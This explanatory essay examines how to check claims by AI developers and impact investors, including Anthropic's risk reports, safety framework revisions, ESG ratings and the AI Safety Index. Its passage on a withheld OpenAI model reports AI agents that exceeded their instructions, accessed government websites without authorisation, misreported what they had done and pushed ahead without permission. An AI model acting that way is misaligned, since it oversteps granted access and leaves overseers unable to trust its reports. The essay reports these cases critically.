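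The second study, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), looked at the circumstances of the testing. It scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside testers, giving each report 0, 1 or 2 points on nine kinds of information, such as what the testers examined, who they were and what access they had. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was tested but only 0.35 for access and resources. Only seven of the 20 included any information about the testers' access to the model, computing power or time. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a model failed a test after the testers had made a serious effort for a month or had tried for only an afternoon.

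Process integrity, which includes how the testers were chosen and paid, had the lowest average, 0.15. Only three reports gave such details, mostly about the people who provided human scores for comparison. No report stated when its findings would stop applying, such as after further training or a change in the tools around the model. A developer can therefore keep citing an old result without breaking any condition of the original report.

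### Anthropic's claim about automated research

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 lays out its arguments more fully. One section covers automated research, in which AI does the work of scientists and engineers. Anthropic worries that very rapid progress of this kind could upset the balance of power between countries or, if the AI had dangerous goals, leave people unable to control it. Anthropic claims that the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, is "very low", because the model is far from able to fully automate this work. It supports this claim with five kinds of evidence.

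| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 | Threshold given in the section |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average | None |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks | None |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | 0.613 | 0.6, below which the model is not equal to an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None said it met the threshold | A better than 50% chance that it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools |
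| Pace of improvement between models | Roughly steady over the past year, with low confidence | None |

Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, exceeding the only numerical test threshold in the table, which Anthropic had set at 0.6 on the task designer's judgement. The test could therefore no longer rule out that the model equals a junior researcher, but so small an excess over a threshold set by judgement does not prove that it does. Anthropic published the score although it weakened the company's case, and admitted that concrete tests were becoming less able to support its conclusion.

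The conclusion then rested mainly on the survey. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on survey questions and other material that Anthropic had not published, and found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a less than 50% chance, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero. The survey also introduced its main question by asking about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a low answer.

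Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. If several of them had misread the question, some of the other 11 may also have misread it and given answers that were too reassuring.

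One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) counted this as a significant issue in its original review because Anthropic had treated a missing answer as a "no". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording and published an updated review on that assumption.

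Even a perfect survey would have left a gap between the evidence and the conclusion. Anthropic's own recommendations to the industry describe the danger as AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, but its evidence mostly concerned full automation. METR gives the example of AI that runs every experiment and analyses the results while people still choose the direction of the research. That would not be full automation, but it might make progress much faster. Anthropic counted none of the surveyed staff as expecting the model to replace a junior researcher, yet their median estimate was that it had raised their productivity by 100%. That is a guess about individual work and does not mean that AI progress had doubled in speed, but it shows why acceleration needed its own test.

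METR's scores reflect this gap. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, was uncertain whether that was enough to make the risk low, and still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It based that last conclusion largely on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. The record of public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so the company's claim had less support then than it did later.

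### The same claim six months later

The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", with less conviction, and that its best tests based on set tasks had saturated. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gave two reasons for thinking Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold. Anthropic had not seen AI double the pace of its progress for a sustained period, and the model was "not close to substituting" for its researchers, especially relatively senior ones.

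The first reason improves on February by addressing acceleration directly, but it also needs a baseline. In an invented example, Anthropic's models are improving 2.4 times as fast as before. If extra chips and staff alone would have made progress 1.5 times as fast, AI accounts for a factor of 1.6, which is below the threshold of two. If they would have made it only 1.2 times as fast, AI accounts for a factor of two. An outsider who knows the total speedup still cannot check the conclusion without knowing how much of it Anthropic attributed to AI.

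The second reason sets a higher bar than February's tests, which compared the model with an entry-level researcher. The change makes sense because a model that cannot replace a junior researcher cannot replace the whole staff, so the junior test worked as an early warning. Once a model might pass that test, the developer needs a harder one, although the margin of safety has still shrunk.

Anthropic's August report introduced such a test, CoBench, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In CoBench, a model must find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The best score, 62.8%, came from "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising,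 no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Unlike February's research tasks, CoBench has a stated threshold and room above the current scores. Outsiders can see how far the best model is from the threshold, and will notice if Anthropic raises it when a model gets close. But Anthropic left out problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, already solved reliably, so Model 2's score of 62.8% probably understates the share of all such problems it can diagnose. The score is meaningful only when compared with a threshold set for the same selection of problems.

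Compared with the reports of spring 2025, Anthropic now states more of its thresholds, publishes results that count against it, and has let outsiders examine its reasoning as well as its models. An early example is METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to commit sabotage (METR, 2025). The public still cannot see the internal research tasks, the full survey or the details of how Anthropic monitors the pace of its progress. Anthropic also still runs most of its evaluations itself. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

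### Flattering inputs, missing baselines or honest uncertainty

None of these reviewers found that a developer had falsified its data. C-Quest's staff replaced true survey results with false ones, but nobody has shown that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic obtained a high score on a dangerous ability and reported a lower one.

The main fault in the 2025 reports is the unexplained step from result to conclusion, which most resembles a missing baseline. Readers can't judge a model's danger from a score of 59%, or a preschool's effect from the fact that one child needed special education, unless the claimant says what to compare the figure with. Weak elicitation is more like a flattering input, because each choice about tools or attempts can be defensible even though they all lower the score.

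One omission is closer to selective reporting. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic, in its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, called one biology test saturated and said the test could no longer rule out danger. In its next report, Anthropic stated that the new models were below the threshold on that test but didn't mention the earlier warning. The company may have forgotten the warning or changed its view, but someone who read only the second report would have found the result more reassuring than Anthropic had recently considered it.

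As with the stove companies, the direction of the mistakes in the February 2026 report is informative. The faults in the survey all made the model look less capable, which suggests at least some wishful thinking. But Anthropic has also made mistakes against its own interest, which is consistent with ordinary carelessness. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected a system card whose summary had listed the risk from misalignment (a model acting on goals its developer did not intend) as "low" instead of the "very low" given in the detailed section.

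A more serious error involved the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters were off for some contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August and, according to Mowshowitz, changed its February rating of the related risk from "very low" to "low". The February rating had relied partly on the filters, and the company had not noticed that they were missing from some of its traffic. This is the same error as assuming that every stove is in use. Unlike C-Quest's management, Anthropic reported the fault itself, but the earlier rating had stood for six months.

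Some of these documents also state their uncertainty openly, which makes it easy to recognise. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated certain runs. According to R&D World, discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR said it did not consider any of its figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but readers who want to rely on that conclusion need evidence other than the 71-hour estimate.

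## Promises about future conduct: checking what happens when they bind

Most claims about outcomes, like METR's 71-hour estimate, depend on how one chooses to measure the outcomes. Promises about conduct are easier to check. If a stove company promises to publish a survey every March, anyone with a copy of the promise can look for the survey in April, without knowing how much wood the stoves saved.

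Keeping a promise doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a promised survey may be badly done. Many important promises are also conditional. A company that promises to withdraw any stove that emits too much smoke loses nothing until a stove fails the test, so its record before then is little evidence of whether it would keep the promise when doing so costs it money.

### Four steps, in order

The first step is to save a dated copy of the promise, because a company can replace the text on its website. The next is to identify the condition that triggers the promise and who decides whether it has occurred. The reader then looks for evidence that the condition occurred, and finally checks whether the company changed the wording beforehand.

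Suppose the stove company promises in January to withdraw any stove that emits more than 10 grams of smoke an hour. In May it raises the limit to 15 grams, and in June it reports that its best-selling stove emits 12. The company has followed its current policy all year. Only someone who kept a copy of the January policy can see that the original promise would have required it to withdraw that stove. The old limit may have been a mistake, but the company should be able to explain the mistake without mentioning sales.

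Anthropic makes the first step easy by keeping old versions of its safety framework online. Its version history also includes an admission that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. Anthropic then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. The lapse was trivial, but it could be found because the promise set a specific deadline, whereas nobody could find so small an error in a claim that a risk is "very low".

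### European funds leave Article 9

The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation, which took effect in March 2021, sets out what fund managers must tell investors about sustainability. Article 8 covers funds that promote environmental or social characteristics, and Article 9 those that have sustainable investment as their objective. Lawmakers meant these as disclosure categories, but managers advertised them as grades, with Article 9 as the top one. A manager who put a fund under Article 9 was in effect promising to invest sustainably.

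At first it was unclear how much of an Article 9 fund had to consist of sustainable investments. The European Commission said in July 2021 that all of it did, apart from holdings such as cash and hedges. EU supervisors repeated this in 2022, and detailed rules were due to make managers report the share in a standard form from January 2023. The fund research company Morningstar reported that managers moved 307 funds from Article 9 to Article 8 in the last three months of 2022. These funds held €175 billion, about 40% of all the money in Article 9 funds.

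One reading is that managers had made an inflated claim and withdrew it just before they had to support it with figures. This fits a fund whose manager counted only 60% of its money as sustainable investments. The fund had not met the Commission's standard since July 2021 at the latest.

Managers may instead have been cautious because the law was unclear. The regulation defined "sustainable investment" so loosely that two managers could reasonably disagree about the same company. Managers of funds that tracked the EU's climate benchmarks did not know whether those funds qualified. In April 2023 the Commission replied that they did, and that managers could apply their own definition if they disclosed it. Some managers had therefore moved funds out of a category they qualified for.

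The 307 funds include both kinds, so the total does not show whether a particular fund's earlier claim was inflated or its manager was being cautious. An investor can often tell by checking what share of the fund met the manager's own definition of sustainable on the day before the change. A share far below 100% points to an inflated claim. If the share was close to 100%, or the fund tracked an EU climate benchmark, caution is the better explanation. In either case, reclassification did not by itself change what the fund owned.

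### How a safety framework works

A safety framework consists largely of conditional promises. Anthropic (2026) describes the original idea as "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to help create dangerous weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

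Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. If so, it ran fuller tests to show that the model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold. If it could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This rule prevented a developer from escaping the promise by running inconclusive tests.

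If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic had to apply them or equally good temporary measures. Otherwise, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met these conditions.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. The table compares it with the Anthropic policy that *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced in February 2026.

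| Situation | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: safeguards are not ready | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Anthropic: a rival goes ahead without safeguards | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Promises to delay its most capable models only if it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards |
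| OpenAI: release of a risky model | Allowed only if the risk left after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Allowed only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
| OpenAI: a rival goes ahead without safeguards | No stated exception | "we may adjust our requirements" |

Anthropic's earlier promise was weaker than its reputation suggested, because a footnote already made an exception in case rivals were careless. To use that exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI and press the US government to act. To use its own exception, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

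Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy reverses the default. It promises a delay if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably capable model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon build one can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither condition covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic is also the one judging the evidence, so an outsider would struggle to show that either condition had been met.

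### Whether Anthropic changed the wording first

The pause in version 2.2 applied if a model needed ASL-3 security before Anthropic had it in place. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so by February 2026 that clause was unlikely to trigger a pause. The next pause would have come at a higher level, and Anthropic had not finished writing the requirements for it. No public evidence shows that a model had reached such a level, so Anthropic does not appear to have broken its promise to pause in the narrow sense.

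Anthropic changed the wording first, and it announced that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels. The old policy set a threshold at the abilities of an entry-level researcher, with whom Anthropic had compared Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed this threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of research.

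Readers lost an early and fairly concrete warning when the lower threshold was removed, but the change did not cancel a pause. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model with dangerous goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

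The higher threshold is harder for outsiders to apply, because they would need Anthropic's internal records to check either of its two conditions. From July, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, models normally improve ninefold in a year, measured by the computing power and efficiency that go into them, so at double the pace they would improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

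Anthropic made an earlier revision even closer to the time when a promise would bind. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It defined insiders as people with standing access to systems that handle model weights, or the ability to request temporary access. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had activated ASL-3.

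Anthropic made the change because it expected the danger from biological weapons to come mostly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from tricks that defeat a model's refusals than from theft by an employee. This reasoning is plausible, and Anthropic recorded the change openly. Still, anyone relying on the March version would have expected more protection against theft by employees than the company had when it announced that it met the standard.

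### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument for the February revision is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic adds that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. It had hoped governments would step in by the time the requirements became very demanding, but governments moved slowly.

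The argument about rivals is serious, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. Mainly its forecast of government action had changed, so the original promise was less secure than it looked. Anthropic also illustrates how difficult the higher levels are with SL5, a security standard that the research organisation RAND calls "currently not possible". But in version 3.0 Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower, even for AI that can automate research, so the example makes the task look harder than its own recommendations do.

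Anthropic could have kept the old promise and defined ASL-4 so leniently that it would always comply. It considered doing this but decided it would violate the spirit of the policy. Withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than redefining it so that it never binds, and critics should give the company credit for that. The new policy also contains some promises that are easy to test, such as publishing a Risk Report every three to six months.

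PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. The AI Safety Index, a scorecard of AI developers, also reports weakened pledges.

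The critics are right that the promise lost its value just when it might have begun to constrain the company. A pledge to pause matters most to the public when a company badly wants to continue. If the company can withdraw it as that moment approaches, the pledge is closer to a statement of current intentions. But saying that Anthropic "broke its commitments" goes too far for the pause itself, because the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy and nobody has shown that the condition for pausing was met.

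The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose researchers co-wrote the *Safetywashing* study, took the criticism further on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a public statement accusing Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February revision, according to Constantin (2026) in *'Not a safe AI company'*. By 24 November the statement had over 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, according to the Center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

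The number of signatures is weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct, since few signatories can have seen inside the company. The signatories also disagree with one another, and Constantin notes that they include the writer known as Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development. People can agree that Anthropic's words and actions conflict whether they think the warnings are exaggerated or the race is reckless. Readers can verify the February revision for themselves, unlike the rest of the case.

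### Models that developers held back

Developers have sometimes accepted delays. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The week before, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

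The *Wall Street Journal* gives the most detailed account. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. In testing, the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

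News outlets agreed on the reason but not on what OpenAI had decided. The Associated Press called it a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of later, more capable models. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) also called it a cancellation. The difference affects how much credit OpenAI deserves for restraint. A company that skips one release loses some sales but can keep building more powerful models.

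The decision is good evidence that internal safety tests can stop a product at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the published framework can. The April 2025 version ties its thresholds to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, but Jain's reasons concerned honesty and permission. OpenAI seems to have applied a standard that outsiders could not have used to predict the decision. It will resume training only if it is "confident" of having additional safeguards, which only OpenAI can judge. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due at the White House, when a show of caution was useful, though that does not make the test results less real.

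On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no specific incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also describes a delay in training, but CNN's report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), describes a pause in general release. A company that pauses only releases can keep training models and using them internally, so anyone checking the promise should save a copy of Amodei's essay rather than rely on a headline.

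Even a delay needs a baseline:

delay = actual start of training − start planned before the announcement

Six weeks from the announcement is 11 January 2027, but outsiders can use that date to test the claim only if training would otherwise have begun immediately. If Anthropic would have waited three weeks for new chips anyway, safety accounts for only three weeks of the delay. Outsiders would need to see the earlier schedule to work out how much of the delay was due to safety.

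Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, at least at first, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Other news may have affected the price, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. The delay shows that Anthropic will slow down when it chooses to, as an April revision of its policy explicitly allowed, but not that it would do so if investors objected.

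In the same essay, Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also asked for rules that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Such rules would be close to the promise Anthropic gave up in February, but would also bind its competitors. His position is consistent with the company's argument about rivals, but the public does not yet have such rules and no longer has Anthropic's promise.

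### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The executives were Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

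The accord has four points. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promise "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to consider the auditor's findings. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also lists protection against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems.

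These promises differ in how easily anyone could detect a breach. A company with no outside auditor or no board committee would clearly be breaking its promise, but because there is no deadline, it could always say it was still making arrangements. A company whose agents broke into someone else's computers would have to explain the failure, but it could argue that the accord did not require perfect protection. "Robust" is the hardest word to test, because two companies could adopt very different controls and both call them robust. A company that already had controls, an auditor and a committee could keep most of the accord without changing anything.

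Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a motive to expose a breach, but they cannot see one another's internal controls, and a company that has also fallen short has a reason to keep quiet. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will become law. For now, a signatory that breaks it mainly risks its reputation, unless it also makes a false statement that a court or regulator can punish.

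## Raters and auditors: checking who has checked, and what they saw

Under the White House accord, six companies promised to have an independent outside auditor assess their controls, but such an assessment can involve very different kinds of work. Suppose three outsiders examine the stove fund. A rating agency reads its annual reports and gives it a B. A verifier confirms that the fund has a written procedure for surveying households and a manager responsible for it. A research team draws 200 households at random from the sales records and visits them to see what they cook on. The fund can truthfully call each of these an independent assessment, but only the home visits test whether families use the stoves. The fund could improve its rating by writing fuller reports and satisfy the verifier by writing better procedures, but to do better in the home visits it would need more families to cook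 on the stoves.

Readers should also find out who paid the assessor, what the assessor could see and who could block the report. The audit-card study found that most AI evaluation reports don't describe the testers' access. The power to block a report matters even if every assessor is honest. If ten funds each commission a report and the four that receive unfavourable ones withhold them, the public sees only the six favourable reports.

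### Why ESG raters disagree

Agencies compile ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings of companies from company reports, public data, surveys and news. According to MIT Sloan, investors and other interested parties usually hire the agencies, so they have less reason to flatter a company than an assessor paid by that company. The agencies still disagree a great deal. An early version of the best-known study of these ratings found an average correlation of 0.61 between five agencies' scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. If the scores follow a bell curve, two agencies with that correlation will rank two randomly chosen companies in opposite orders about 29% of the time.

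*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), the published version of the study, added a sixth agency, sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into common categories, and traced the disagreement to three sources. Differences in scope, meaning which subjects an agency considers, accounted for 38% of the disagreement. Differences in measurement, where agencies judge the same subject by different indicators, accounted for 56%. Differences in weight, meaning how much each subject counts towards the total, accounted for the other 6%.

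An invented example shows how the way a rater measures each category can affect a company's score much more than the weights do. A rater gives the stove company 9 out of 10 for labour practices, because it has a written safety policy, and 6 for emissions. With equal weights, the company scores 7.5. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the method at a time. The numbers are chosen to produce roughly the proportions in the study.

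| Change to the rater's method | New score | Difference from 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: also count lobbying, on which the company gets 3 | 6.0 | −1.5 |
| Measurement: judge labour practices by accident records, which earn a 4, instead of by the written policy | 5.0 | −2.5 |
| Weight: count labour practices for 60% of the total instead of 50% | 7.8 | +0.3 |

An investor who disagrees only with a rating's weights can recalculate the total to suit her own values. If she disagrees with how something was measured, she has to look at the underlying indicators, because no set of weights will turn a score for having a safety policy into a score for having few accidents.

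Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influences its scores in particular categories. A company's good mark for labour practices may therefore be partly due to its good mark for emissions, so the two marks together are weaker evidence than they appear.

Credit raters can eventually learn who was right, because a borrower either repays or defaults. ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome, and Berg (2025), in a later summary also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, expects the disagreement to persist for that reason. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making every agency use the same method. They argue that this would fix an imperfect measure in place, invite companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. They also find that the scores contain real information despite the disagreement, especially about the relationship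 between ESG and share returns. Investors can use the ratings, but they should consult more than one and disregard small differences between companies.

### What verifiers check under the Operating Principles

The Operating Principles for Impact Management are nine rules for running a portfolio that is meant to do good, including rules on setting objectives, estimating impact before investing and monitoring it afterwards. The ninth requires each signatory to publish a yearly statement of how far it follows the rules and to have its impact systems independently verified at regular intervals, as Better Society Capital, a British social investor and signatory, explains in *Why are the Operating Principles for Impact Management important?*

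One of the main verifiers is BlueMark, which grew out of a consultancy called Tideline. Its founding investors include the Rockefeller Foundation, a long-standing promoter of impact investing. BlueMark's *Verifier Statement* (2026), issued in January, covered the Scottish National Investment Bank, which had £1.02 billion under the principles. In April, BlueMark issued a similar statement for ImpactConnect, which had $300.2 million. Each investor hired BlueMark to assess how closely its management system matched the principles. The £1.02 billion is the amount of money the bank manages under its system, not an amount of impact that BlueMark verified.

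Suppose the stove fund's handbook requires a household survey every year and a committee to discuss the results. The verifier reads the handbook, interviews the manager and asks for the minutes of the last meeting. The survey found 14,000 of the 20,000 stoves in use, the committee discussed it, and the fund passes. It would also pass if the survey had found only 2,000 in use, as long as the committee discussed that. A process check can therefore approve a fund whose own records show it is failing. The check still has some value, because without a survey the fund might never learn that its stoves were unused, and the committee gives someone the job of reviewing the results.

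BlueMark's *Making the Mark* (2022) draws this distinction between "practice", meaning whether an investor has the systems to contribute to its intended impact, and "performance reporting", meaning how far the investor has achieved the intended results. BlueMark sells checks of both, so a reader who sees its name in an impact report needs to find out which one the investor bought. Even a check of performance may not settle which baseline the results should be compared with.

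Verifiers get most of their information from the client. BlueMark's *Making the Mark* (2021) states that BlueMark relied on the accuracy and completeness of the material its clients provided. This is normal in verification and cheaper than visiting villages, but C-Quest's verifiers also worked from C-Quest's data and missed the fraud.

A signatory can evidently meet the rules on publishing its verification without disclosing its detailed marks. Better Society Capital published BlueMark's assessment of how closely it followed each principle, along with the suggestions for improvement, and described this as going beyond what was required. This alone means readers are likely to see more good marks than bad ones.

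BlueMark also combines its clients' results into benchmarks. One edition covered 84 verifications of investors who together managed $206 billion, according to OnImpact. The 2024 edition looked at 23 clients who had been verified more than once and found that identifying gaps could lead to real improvements in practice (BlueMark, 2024). That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because investors who come back for a second verification are probably keener than those who don't, and a client who follows a verifier's advice will naturally do better when the same verifier returns. The finding is also about improvements in investors' systems, and does not show that the people those investors meant to help were any better off.

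### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the equivalent of an ESG rating for AI developers. The summer edition, published in July, grades nine companies from A+ to F on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. "Existential safety" mostly concerns whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of AI more capable than people. Seven reviewers graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their assessments.

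| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

The index mainly grades how companies behave and what they disclose. Its evidence comes from model reports, research papers, benchmark results, news articles and a voluntary company survey. A C+ therefore doesn't measure how harmless Claude is, and nobody could use it to work out how likely a model is to help with a weapon. All nine companies did better on information sharing than on existential safety. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company can improve its grade by publishing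 more, without changing its models.

That is a limitation but not a serious fault, since more disclosure lets everyone else check more. It does make low grades hard to interpret. The institute recommends that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral each publish a full safety framework. A company that hasn't published one may be careless, or it may keep its rules private, and a reviewer working from public documents can't easily tell which. The reviewers can to some extent compare what companies say with what they do, and the institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI in its summary.

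The small gaps in the table deserve little weight. On the institute's scale, a B- requires 2.7 and a C+ requires 2.3, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. If the score is a plain average of 42 grades, from seven reviewers in six areas, one reviewer raising OpenAI from a C to a B in one area would have added 0.024, about enough to restore the C+ it had in the previous edition. Its drop to a C is therefore weak evidence of a harsher judgement on its conduct. The 2.33-point gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to explain this way.

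The ESG results make it useful to know how much the reviewers disagreed, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential. An average of 2.28 could come from seven similar opinions or seven very different ones. The study of ESG raters was possible only because each agency gives out its own scores. The rater effect may also apply here, since a reviewer who thinks well of a company may grade it generously in every area. Anthropic's grades range from B+ to D+, which suggests that the reviewers did at least distinguish between areas.

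The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter in 2023 asking developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. It describes the index as impartial, and also as a way to create "reputational pressure" on companies. The reviewers were volunteers, most of them academics, but they included the founder of Encode, which lobbies for AI regulation. Unlike a verifier who hopes a client will return, an organisation with these aims has an incentive to mark harshly, because a table full of high marks would weaken its case for tougher rules. Readers who suspect harsh marking can look at the evidence, which the full report sets out indicator by indicator. Because the index draws on public material, the institute can grade companies that refuse to answer its survey.

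Grades also go out of date. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the C+ is an opinion based on what it had seen by then. The index does not reflect Anthropic's disclosure in August that its bioweapon filters had been off for some contractor chats, or OpenAI's decision in September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

### METR inside Anthropic

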